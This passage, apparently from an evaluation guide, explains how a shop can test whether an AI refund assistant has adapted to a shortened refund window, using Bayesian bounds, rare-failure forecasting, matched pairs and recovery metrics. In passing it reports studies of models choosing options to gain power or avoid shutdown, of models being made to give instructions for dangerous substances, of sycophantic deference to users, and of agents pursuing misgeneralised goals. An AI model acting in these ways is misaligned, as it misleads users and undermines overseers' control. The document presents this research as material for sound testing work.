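Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses only the few prior beliefs that the assessor can defend, rather than a complete set. It finds the worst prediction for the new system across all complete sets of beliefs consistent with those few. In their main example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than one request in 1,000. The worst-case expected failure probability of the new system then depends on c and on how many tests the new system has passed without a failure.

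| Clean tests of the new system | Certain it is no worse (c = 1) | 90% confident (c = 0.9) | No confidence (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 11.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 0.51% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 100% |

The sharp fall after ten tests happens because the worst case before testing allows for a new system that fails every time, and ten clean tests make that very unlikely. These figures are averages over the assessor's beliefs, so they are not comparable with the 95% bounds above. By those bounds, ten clean runs on their own would leave a failure rate of 26% possible.

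Without the "no worse" assumption, the old record contributes nothing. The 100% means that the remaining beliefs are too weak to rule out any failure rate, however many tests the new system passes, not that the new system is expected to fail. The shop would have to fall back on the zero-failure bound from its 300 new runs, which is about 1%. Even with the assumption, the worst case in this example never drops below one in 1,000, because that is the lowest failure rate the assessor would vouch for in the old system. It could fall further if the assessor had grounds for stronger beliefs, such as some probability that the old system has no faults at all.

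Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor who is certain a new system is no worse than the old one can still underestimate its failure rate by using the old system's range of likely failure rates as the starting belief about the new one. In one of their settings, after 100,000 tests without a failure, this method gives an expected failure rate of about 9 in a million, while the worst case consistent with "no worse" is about 26 in a million. The gap arises because very bad systems usually fail early in testing. If the redesign turned some potentially very bad systems into moderately bad ones, more of them would pass the tests, and a clean result would be less reassuring.

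*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the approach as covering both an unchanged system in a new environment and a replacement system in the old one. Two related papers give the assessor a different quantity. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) derives the least confidence an assessor can have in a given bound after both the old and new systems have run without failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will operate without failure, which is closer to what a shop manager wants to know.

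The hard part is justifying c, which the assessor must do. For the model replacement, the shop could cite earlier updates and a comparison of the two versions on the same requests, which might support a value of about 0.9. For the Spanish-speaking customers, "no worse" would mean that the assistant errs no more often in Spanish than it did in English, and the shop has no relevant records. For the refund window, the "no worse" assumption is false unless something in the system adjusted. The old assistant's long record of approving day-20 requests is evidence of behaviour that the shop now needs to change.

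### Forecasting failures that have not appeared

The calculations so far treat each run as a success or failure. Repeating a query can provide more information, because a language model may answer it differently each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If the assistant wrongly approves a day-20 request in 2 of 100 attempts, that request has an estimated elicitation probability of 2%, and a single attempt would usually miss the problem.

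If query i has elicitation probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure when the system answers n queries once each is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

Much of this risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high values. Jones and colleagues therefore try to predict the highest values in a much larger set of queries. They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores should rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

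As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. The tenfold increase in queries has then multiplied −log p by two thirds, from 6.9 to 4.6. If that pattern continues, two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.1 and then 2.0. The forecast is therefore that the worst query in 10,000 will elicit a failure about 5% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13% of the time. A test that tried each of 1,000 queries once could easily have shown no failures.

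In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, intended to extract instructions for making it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86%. The method underestimated the true value, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

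They also tested a less hostile setting, using 100,000 system prompts that gave a model ordinary jobs in areas such as sales and medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to gain power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The prompts and questions were synthetic, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

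A factor of ten is a wide margin for a refund assistant, although it may be enough to tell whether a failure is weeks or years away. The number of answers needed is a bigger obstacle. In most of the experiments, the researchers read the probability of a particular output directly from the model. A shop that buys access to a model may not be able to do this, and would then have to run each query many times. When Jones and colleagues used repeated runs, they took 100 answers per query, and 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced any failure. If nothing fails even then, there are no scores to fit a line to.

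*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the related problem of precisely estimating the probability of one particular rare event. Its method could supply the elicitation probabilities that a forecast like Jones and colleagues' starts from.

Like the zero-failure bound, the forecasts depend on test queries and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues assume this and study only an increase in the number of queries. They suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta test, and OpenAI has made forecasts from production conversations. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people put models to new uses. If the shop fits its line to last year's English requests, its forecast applies only to a larger number of similar requests. To forecast failures under the 14-day window, it would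 have to sample requests from day 15 to day 30, score them against the new rule, and fit the line again.

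## Build tests that an unadapted system would fail

The assistant can have a low failure rate on typical requests without having adapted, because most refund requests have the same answer under the 30-day and 14-day rules. Passing a test is evidence of adaptation only to the extent that an adapted assistant is more likely to pass than an unadapted one. The shop can check this before running the test by working out how an assistant that still used the 30-day window would score.

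### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a manager has a rough idea of how probable it is that the assistant has adapted. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a pass on that estimate:

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass | adapted) / P(pass | not adapted)

The odds are the probability that the assistant has adapted divided by the probability that it has not. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

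Say the shop writes 200 new refund questions with answers under the 14-day rule and sets the pass mark at 90%. Twelve of the questions concern purchases 15 to 30 days old. An assistant that still uses the old rule gets those 12 wrong and the other 188 right, so it scores 94% and passes. An adapted assistant is also practically certain to pass, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, and a manager who thought adaptation 50% likely before the test should still think so afterwards.

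The shop's earlier pass mark of 95% would have failed the old-rule assistant, but by only two questions. If the test had included ten questions that the old rule gets wrong instead of 12, the assistant would have scored exactly 95% and passed. Whether a higher pass mark catches the assistant therefore depends on the mix of questions. Scoring the 12 questions separately is more reliable, since the old rule gets all of them wrong.

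### Forty matched pairs

Twelve questions is a small test, and an assistant that refused every request would get all of them right. The shop can fix both problems by writing 40 matched pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair have the same customer, kettle, price and wording, and only the age of the purchase differs. The assistant should approve the request at 10 days and decline it at 20, and it earns credit for the pair only if it does both.

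The old rule approves both requests in each pair, so it gets half of the 80 questions right and none of the pairs. Always refusing gives the same scores. Deciding each request by coin toss would get about ten pairs right.

The shop might require 36 correct pairs out of 40. An adapted assistant that gets each pair right 95% of the time would pass about 95% of the time. One that gets 85% of pairs right would pass about a quarter of the time, and one that gets 70% right would pass about three times in a thousand. To exclude the 85% assistant more reliably, the shop needs more pairs or a stricter threshold.

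An assistant still following the old rule should never pass, which would make the likelihood ratio infinite, but the shop must allow for mistakes in the test, such as cases that leaked to the engineer who edited the prompt. If it puts an unadapted assistant's chance of passing at 2% and an adapted one's at 95%, the ratio is 0.95/0.02, or about 48. After a pass, a manager who had been 50% confident that the assistant had adapted would be 98% confident, and one who had been 10% confident would be 84% confident.

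By this calculation, 40 correct pairs out of 40 are strong evidence against the old rule, but the zero-failure bound still applies, so the failure rate on such pairs could be as high as 7%.

A model that applies a 14-day window by default, regardless of the page, has also not adapted, but it would get every pair right. The shop can catch it by keeping the request fixed at day 20 and changing the window on the page, from 14 days in one run to 30 in the other. The table shows how four invented assistants would score if 130 of the 200 questions call for approval.

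| Assistant | 200 questions | 40 pairs differing in purchase age | 40 pairs differing in the policy page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves up to day 30, whatever the page gives | 188 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves up to day 14, whatever the page gives | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| Follows the page | 200 | 40 | 40 |

### Building the test

The shop can build such a test in six steps.

1. Take the requests on which the old and new requirements disagree, here those from day 15 to day 30.
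2. Pair each one with a nearly identical request that has a different answer.
3. Add cases where nothing should change, such as requests on day 5 and day 45, so that an assistant which has merely become stricter or more erratic fails them.
4. Run the unadapted comparison system, a version known not to have adjusted, on every case.
5. Set the threshold after seeing the comparison system's score and before running the new assistant.
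6. Keep the cases away from anyone who edits the prompt or trains the model, and write a separate set for them to work with.

The shop's best comparison system is probably the new model with the old prompt and the 30-day page. The assistant from before the changes would also work, but it runs on a different model, so a difference in scores could come from the model rather than the new rule. A few lines of code can simulate an assistant that always refuses or always applies 30 days. If any of these systems passes, the shop should fix the test before using it.

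### Evidence that pairs find what averages miss

Researchers in natural-language processing have used similar pairs for years. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to examples from ten existing datasets, usually changing the right answer. For instance, they changed a few words to make a negative film review positive. They call an example and its edited versions a contrast set, and measure consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right.

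On film reviews, a model that was 93.8% accurate on the original test was 84.2% accurate on the edited reviews and consistent on 77.8% of the sets. The gap was wider on a task that involved judging whether a sentence about a pair of photographs was true. Accuracy fell from 76.4% on the original test to 61.1% on the edited examples, and consistency was 30.1%. Among the tasks with a single clear choice, consistency was lowest on sentence parsing, at 17.3%. The parser had to decide whether a phrase belonged with the verb or the noun before it, and it nearly always kept its original choice when an edit had changed the correct answer.

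Edited examples might be harder than the originals. To check, researchers who had not written the examples answered them for four of the datasets. Their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, much less than the models' scores did on most of the tasks. The shop can test its staff the same way, and if they disagree about a pair, the policy page is probably unclear.

Most edits took only one to three minutes, which comes to 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Gardner's team advises against watching a model's answers while writing the edits, because the set then becomes a collection of that model's particular mistakes.

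These models are old, and a current one would probably do much better. But a test can separate good systems from weak ones even if the good ones pass it easily. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) applies matched pairs to detecting misogyny in text that mixes Hindi and English, where a slur can be an insult or part of a complaint about one. Simple classifiers scored between 0.68 and 0.93, with pair consistency of at most 0.82, while a strong language model given instructions on the distinction reached the top of the scale. The shop's pairs should work the same way, since an assistant that follows the 14-day rule should pass them easily.

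The shop, not another model, should write the required answers. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines the use of language models to check the labels of paired sentences, one grammatical and one not. Its data include every individual human judgment on 348 English pairs and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. It investigates the risk that the checkers resemble the models under test, and reports that their checking makes the benchmarks easier for language models. If a checker shares a mistake with the assistant, it may reject the cases that would have exposed the mistake. Refund decisions are easier to label than grammar, since a program can compute them from the purchase date.

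Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as having only negative predictive power, meaning that failing them shows a model has the wrong rule, but passing them cannot confirm that it has the right one, because nobody can label every input near an example. This is correct if "confirm" means "prove", but a pass can still make adaptation much more probable by making the most likely alternatives improbable. It is not evidence against alternatives that would also pass.

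### Cases where nothing should change

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for the third step that borrows from software engineering to test language systems. It includes invariance tests, which change something that should not affect the answer, and directional tests, which change something that should move the answer in a known direction. For the shop, changing the customer's name would be an invariance test, and making the purchase date later would be a directional test.

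The researchers tried the method on commercial products that rate how positive a text is. Changing a place name altered the rating in 20.8% of cases for Google's product and 14.8% for Amazon's. When they added plainly negative phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines, Google's rating became more positive in 34.6% of cases. All the commercial products nearly always failed on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The tests date from November 2019, so they show what the method can detect, not how well today's products perform.

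Both kinds of test need only an expectation about how two answers should relate, so the shop can take real requests from its records, change the purchase date and check how the decision changes, without first working out the right answer to every request by hand. It still has to know which requests have exceptions that make the date irrelevant.

CheckList also helped people who already tested carefully. The Microsoft team responsible for one of the products spent about five hours with it and found many bugs they had not known about. In a separate study, 18 practitioners spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those given CheckList's templates and list of abilities found an average of 6.2 significant bugs each, compared with 2.2 for those without either. These counts rely on the participants' own severity ratings, but another person who rated the same bugs reached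 nearly identical totals.

Invariance tests are weak evidence on their own, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass any the shop could write. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy with how often they gave the same answer to reworded questions. Among larger models, the more accurate ones also tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models the relationship was reversed (−0.51), and some of the most consistent models consistently gave wrong answers.

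### Changing the rule itself

The pairs that differ in the policy page correspond to what *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) calls counterfactual tasks. A counterfactual test changes the conditions under which a task applies but keeps the method of solution the same, whereas an ordinary test changes only the inputs. For example, 14 + 25 is 39 in ordinary arithmetic but 40 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. A model that has learned addition in general should get both right, while one that has mostly learned common sums will do worse in base 9.

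Wu's team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 such tasks. These included a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the normal ones. The team concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. The shop's assistant might likewise follow a changed page in most conversations and go back to a familiar number in the rest.

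A model can also fail an altered task because it never took in the new conditions. The researchers therefore added a comprehension check to each task, a much simpler question whose answer changes under the new conditions. For base 9, they asked for the next number, which after 18 is 20. The shop can ask its assistant how many days customers have to request a refund. If the assistant answers 30, the new page probably isn't reaching the model. If it answers 14 but then approves a request made on day 20, it has received the new limit but isn't applying it, perhaps because of the worked example in its prompt. An engineer would repair these two failures differently.

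The choice of new rule also matters, because a model may favour familiar values. Wu and colleagues tested arithmetic in less common bases (9 and 11) as well as more common ones (8 and 16) to see whether familiarity helped. Windows of 7, 14 and 30 days are familiar, so using 9 or 23 days instead makes the test stricter without making the arithmetic harder.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found the same weakness in newer models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results. When the questions gave rules that contradicted what the models had learned, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with seven billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with three billion. In their written reasoning, the models returned to memorised facts. Both models are small, so the size of the drop may be different for the one the shop uses.

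*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six much stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact were different. All of them were far from perfect, although they did better on scientific and technical questions. Answering these questions requires working through long chains of consequences, whereas a refund decision requires comparing two numbers. The result is a reason to test changed rules directly, but it doesn't imply that a strong model will mishandle a 9-day window.

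A rule that the model learned in training needs a slightly different test. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) studies models that are trained on a company's policy so that the text doesn't have to appear in every prompt. In one of its tests, the model is told that part of the policy has changed and given the new wording, followed by a customer's query. If the shop had trained its assistant on decisions under the 30-day rule, this test would show whether telling the assistant about the change is enough or the shop has to retrain it.

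### The coin and the comparison system

An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows the value of an unadapted comparison system. The player starts at the left of each level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it became very good at reaching the coin. Going to the coin and going to the right-hand end were the same thing in every training level, so no score on those levels could distinguish the two. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

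A player who ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often their agent would touch an invisible coin, and used that rate as the baseline. In a follow-up named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 points might come entirely from the standard agent's skill at staying alive. Likewise, if the shop's assistant gets half of the 80 questions in the matched pairs right, it has done no better than the comparison system, which has not adapted at all.

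A low score also needs explaining, because an agent may miss the coin either by pursuing the wrong target or by playing badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates these causes in another game, in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. The researchers check the agent's general ability on levels where the cheese is in the corner. On levels where the cheese is elsewhere, they score it once for reaching the cheese and once for reaching the corner. Agents that did badly at reaching the cheese did well at reaching the corner, so they were competently pursuing the wrong target.

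The shop can use the same method with very little extra work by scoring every decision against both the new rule and the old one. If the assistant's errors on day-15 to day-30 requests are all approvals and it makes few errors elsewhere, it is following the 30-day rule. If its errors are scattered, the cause is something else, such as a misread date.

A few discriminating cases can also help a system to adapt, so the engineers should have their own set. In the original study, agents did much better at pursuing the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which agents learned to find the coin anywhere if training had spread it over the rightmost 20% of the level.

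### Passing by rarely changing an answer

Some tests check that a system keeps its answer when it should, but not that it changes its answer when it should. Tests of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to defer to what a user seems to believe, often have this form. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic. In a typical test, the model answers a question correctly, the user objects without giving a reason, and the evaluator counts how often the model gives way, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

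*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures both unsupported yielding and rational updating. Unsupported yielding is how often a model abandons a correct first answer after the user suggests a wrong one and asks whether it is sure. Rational updating is how often the model corrects a wrong first answer after receiving a note containing evidence for the right one. A good model has a low rate of unsupported yielding and a high rate of rational updating.

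The experiment covered four open-weight models (anyone can download their weights) and four sets of questions. On average, Llama-3.1-8B gave up a correct answer under pressure 70.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 60.7% of the time. Qwen3-8B gave up a correct answer 17.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 53.7% of the time. Presenting the same note as the user's own opinion reduced the average correction rate for every model, so the apparent source of the evidence also mattered.

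The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, given as changes in percentage points, show how much the effect depended on the questions.

| Training | Questions | Yielding to pressure | Correcting after evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Resist pressure | Little-known people and things | −41.9 | +9.6 |
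| Accept evidence | Mathematics | +11.7 | +15.0 |
| Both | Fact-checking | −26.4 | +0.9 |

On the fact-checking questions, the first kind of training would have greatly improved the model's score on a sycophancy test, but the model lost much of its ability to correct itself. On the little-known facts, the same kind of training improved both behaviours, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Training for both behaviours helped, but some trade-off remained in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why changing one often disturbs the other. Their models were small, and the notes they used always supported the right answer, so the results do not cover conflicting or false evidence.

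Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, studied larger commercial models and reached a similar view. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence that supported one answer, and attributed that sentence to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 all followed some false claims from sources other than the user, and they followed apparently credible sources more often than the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. Shapira et al. conclude that models have a useful general process for revising answers as new information arrives, and that sycophancy is partly a failure of this process, which gives the user's opinion too much weight.

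They then compared how often each model adopted a suggested answer. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true.

| Model | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks far more resistant to sycophancy than Sonnet 5 in the first column, but the second column shows that it also rarely changed its answer when the suggestion came from an expert, a textbook or a tool. Sonnet 5 changed its answer for nearly every source. The gap between the columns was 6 points for Opus 5 and 20 for Sonnet 5, so by this rough measure Sonnet 5 distinguished more between the sources, even though it looks worse on a sycophancy test.

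These figures do not show that either model is the better choice. One sentence saying that a professor prefers option B is weak evidence, and a model that has worked out the answer may be right to keep it. Opus 5 may also have been more confident in its first answers. To address possible differences in confidence between models, Shapira and colleagues changed one model at a time. They added instructions against sycophancy, and in open-weight models they also adjusted internal activity. Deference to the user and deference to credible sources fell together, with a correlation of 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones.

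A further experiment zeroed 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two open-weight models, using only examples of sycophancy to choose them. Sycophancy fell and general ability barely changed, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from credible sources. Zeroing 1,000 similar weights chosen at random also left general ability intact, so zeroing that many weights was not enough by itself to damage the models.

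A developer who measures only one side could miss such a loss. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train models to answer a question containing a user's wrong suggestion the same way they would without it. This reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's commercial model, and in several smaller models. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model picked the wrong suggestion and how accurate it was on unmodified questions. Neither measure would show whether the model had also become less willing to accept a correct suggestion.

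The shop has the same two risks, since customers will argue with refusals. It can write pairs of tests that begin with the assistant declining a request on day 20. In one version, the customer says the decision is unfair and asks again. In the other, the customer says the parcel arrived late, and the carrier's record in the order database confirms it was delivered ten days ago. If the shop counts its window from delivery, the assistant should keep its decision in the first version and change it in the second. An engineer who adds "do not let customers talk you out of the policy" to the prompt should rerun both versions.

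### Shallow cues

The matched pairs exclude the old rule, but an assistant could pass all 40 by following one of many other wrong rules instead of the 14-day rule. If every pair compares day 10 with day 20, the assistant could refuse whenever the number 20 appears. It could also apply a 12-day or 18-day window and get every pair right.

Some of this is easy to fix. Pairs at days 14 and 15 rule out every window except the right one, and pairs at days 30 and 31, where the assistant should refuse both, check that its answer doesn't change at the old boundary. The shop can also vary the wording. Some customers should give a date, some should write "about three weeks ago", and some should give no date, so that the assistant has to look up the order.

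*PolicyBank* (2026) builds variation of this kind into a test of customer-service agents. It takes an existing benchmark where the written policy and the required answers sometimes disagree, and treats each disagreement as a policy update. It then tests each update on a simplified case, on the same issue with a different customer, and on a more complex variant. In one complex variant, a third customer offers very little information. An agent that has memorised the first case will probably fail on the others.

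Tests that vary one thing at a time can still leave two cues tied together. In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had never separated colour from shape, so the agent's preference between them didn't show until both changed at once. The shop should also combine its changes, for example in a Spanish message about a day-15 purchase with a refund large enough to need staff review. If every Spanish test case is one that should be approved, an assistant that approves everything in Spanish will pass them all.

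The strictest precaution is to keep one whole kind of change out of development and use it only in the final test. If the engineers develop the assistant using changes to the length of the refund window, the final test could change something else on the policy page, such as who pays for return postage or whether opened items qualify. An assistant that follows those changes too is probably reading the page, because no trick for handling purchase dates would help. If it fails, the shop can still rely on it for refund windows of different lengths, but should test any other policy change separately before applying it to customers.

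## Measure how a system adjusts while it is running

Matched pairs show whether the assistant follows the new rule on the day of the test, but not how many wrong refunds it approved before it started doing so, or whether it would have noticed the change if nobody had edited its prompt. To find out, the shop has to change the rule while the assistant is working and record what happens.

### Changing the rule partway through

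*NovelGym* (2024) describes a platform for testing agents in a game modelled on Minecraft. In its four-phase experiment, researchers train the agent in a stable environment, change something, let the agent continue in the changed environment, and test it again after a fixed time or once its performance has settled. They record the agent's success rate before the change, the immediate drop, the time it takes to recover, its final success rate, and any change in how long it takes to finish the task.

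The shop can do this on a copy of its system with invented customers. Suppose the assistant keeps notes from one conversation to the next. In the copy, the refund tool rejects refunds past the time limit, and the assistant can check the current limit through the tool. Partway through the test, testers cut the limit from 30 days to 14 without announcing it.

The assistant can detect the change from the rejected refunds, and its notes let it use what it learns in later conversations. It needs both the rejections and the notes to learn the new limit from its mistakes.

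In this invented run, testers send ten blocks of 100 requests and cut the limit after block 4. Each block includes ten requests from day 15 to day 30. The testers score the assistant's first decision because the tool then blocks the assistant's mistakes, which would otherwise keep them out of the score. The table gives the number of correct decisions in each block for three versions of the assistant.

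| Assistant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected: checks the tool's limit every time | 98 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Recovering: learns from rejected refunds | 98 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 88 | 88 | 91 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| Never recovers: keeps to 30 days | 98 | 97 | 99 | 98 | 88 | 87 | 88 | 89 | 88 | 88 |

The recovering assistant averages 98 before the change and scores 88 immediately after it, a drop of 10 points. It stays at 88 through blocks 5 and 6 and first improves in block 7, so the delay is about 200 requests. Between blocks 6 and 9 it climbs from 88 to 97, or 3 points per 100 requests. It then stays at 97, having regained nine of the ten points it lost. Its shortfalls from 98 in the last six blocks (10 + 10 + 7 + 3 + 1 + 1) add up to 32 extra wrong decisions over the adjustment.

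| Measure | Unaffected | Recovering | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate drop | 0 | 10 points | 10 points |
| Delay before improving | None | 200 requests | No improvement |
| Speed of recovery | Not applicable | 3 points per 100 requests | 0 |
| Level reached | 98 | 97 | 88 |
| Extra wrong decisions | 0 | 32 | 60 |
| Average over all ten blocks | 98.0 | 94.8 | 92.0 |

All three assistants would pass a test that required an average of 90%. If the testers averaged only the blocks after the change, the assistant that never recovers would score 88% and fail, but only because the test included more late requests than usual. Late requests make up 6% of the shop's ordinary traffic, and at that share the assistant would score about 92% after the change and pass.

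A flat line can mean that the assistant switched to the new rule at once or that the change never affected the requests. Here, the testers know that the old rule gets ten requests in every block wrong, so only an immediate switch explains the flat line. They should also score those ten separately. The recovering assistant gets 0, 0, 3, 7, 9 and 9 of them right in successive blocks after the change, while its score on the other 90 stays at 88, so it has not simply become stricter.

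Scores out of 100 vary by a point or two by chance, so the shop should decide in advance what counts as a response, for example two consecutive blocks at least three points above the lowest score. It should repeat the run with the change at different moments, and run it once with no change. If the score also falls in the run without the change, the cause may be something other than the change, such as cluttered notes.

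In one of *NovelGym*'s experiments, a trader began dealing with the agent only from one square away. One agent combined planning with learning, and started to learn only when a planned action failed. Its success rate fell 50 points, then recovered to 96% after about 96,000 steps. An agent that simply continued learning from its earlier training fell 94 points and also reached 96%, but needed about 351,000 steps, with wide variation between runs. Both would have scored the same on a test at the end. Another experiment added a chest containing everything the agent needed. The success rates of the agents that relied on learning alone barely changed, since their old method still worked.

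### Surprises in Monopoly

Much of this approach comes from research programmes that predate today's language-model agents. In 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited proposals for SAIL-ON, the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes the programme's subject as novelty that violates an agent's assumptions about the world. The programme's categories of novelty ranged from new objects and actions to changed rules and goals.

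The programme's evaluators measured how well an agent detects a change separately from how well it performs afterwards. For detection, *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) lists the percentage of correctly detected trials and the average number of instances an agent needs to detect the novelty. A trial counts as correctly detected only if the agent reports a change after it happens and raises no false alarm before then. For performance after the change, *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical-reasoning tests, uses the pass rate on the last tasks in a trial and the area under the curve of successes, which is larger the earlier and more fully an agent recovers.

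*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports results from Monopoly. Independent evaluators ran trials in which the agent played 100 games against three standard opponents. Starting in one of the games, they changed something for the rest of the trial, such as the rent on a hotel or the order of the properties. The team that built the agent did not know which changes to expect. These are the agent's results for the hardest changes of each kind.

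| Change | Trials with correct detection | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% |
| New classes of object or action | 48% | 28.9% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents or mortgage rates | 75% | 61.5% |
| Changed positions or colour groups of properties | 32% | 81.6% |

The agent won more games than usual after changes to the board layout, although it correctly detected them in fewer than a third of trials. It detected new classes more often but lost most of those games. One likely reason is that the agent valued each position using the current state of the board, so it could account for some changes without detecting them. The refund assistant that checks the tool's limit every time works the same way. Asking an assistant whether it has noticed a new rule is therefore a poor substitute for scoring its decisions.

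The figures are averages over all the games after a change, so they don't show how fast the agent recovered. The programme's "novelty reaction performance" also divides the agent's win rate after the change by a standard opponent's win rate before it. An agent that used to win three times as often as that opponent could win half as often after the change and still score 1.5. For the shop, the assistant's own performance before the change is a better reference.

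### What learning does to old skills

An assistant that learns the 14-day rule may get worse at something else, such as handling faulty goods. DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme (L2M), which began in 2018, developed ways to measure this. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes how the programme alternated between letting a system learn a task and freezing it to test it on all the tasks.

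Performance maintenance is the difference between later scores on a task and the score when the system first learned it. Zero means no overall change, and a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is a ratio, the score on a task the system has not yet learned after it learns another one, divided by the score before. Backward transfer applies the same idea to an old task:

backward transfer = score on task A after learning B / score on task A before learning B

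For both ratios, 1 means no effect. If the assistant handles 92% of faulty-goods claims correctly before it learns the new refund window and 69% afterwards, its backward transfer is 0.75.

One L2M team built a system that played small combat and collecting games within the strategy game StarCraft II. When the system learned each game in one long block, the last version had a forward transfer of 1.42, so experience of one game gave it a 42% better start on another. The team had expected some transfer because most of the games involved similar combat. Backward transfer was 1.0, but performance maintenance was −3.05, which indicates forgetting. The two can differ because backward transfer compares scores on a task just before and just after the system learns a single new one, while performance maintenance compares later scores with those from when the system first learned the task, however many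 tasks it has learned since.

The programme also tried to measure recovery, but failed. Its "performance recovery" measure counted how much experience a system needed to regain its earlier level after each drop, then fitted a line to those counts to see whether recoveries were getting faster. Some systems never regained their earlier level, and noisy scores made it hard to tell whether others had. Baker and colleagues advise against measures that assume a neat curve and recommend a simple threshold for deciding whether a system has learned a task. The shop should therefore report "never recovered" as a result, and should not infer a trend from two or three recoveries.

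### Agents on a simulated phone

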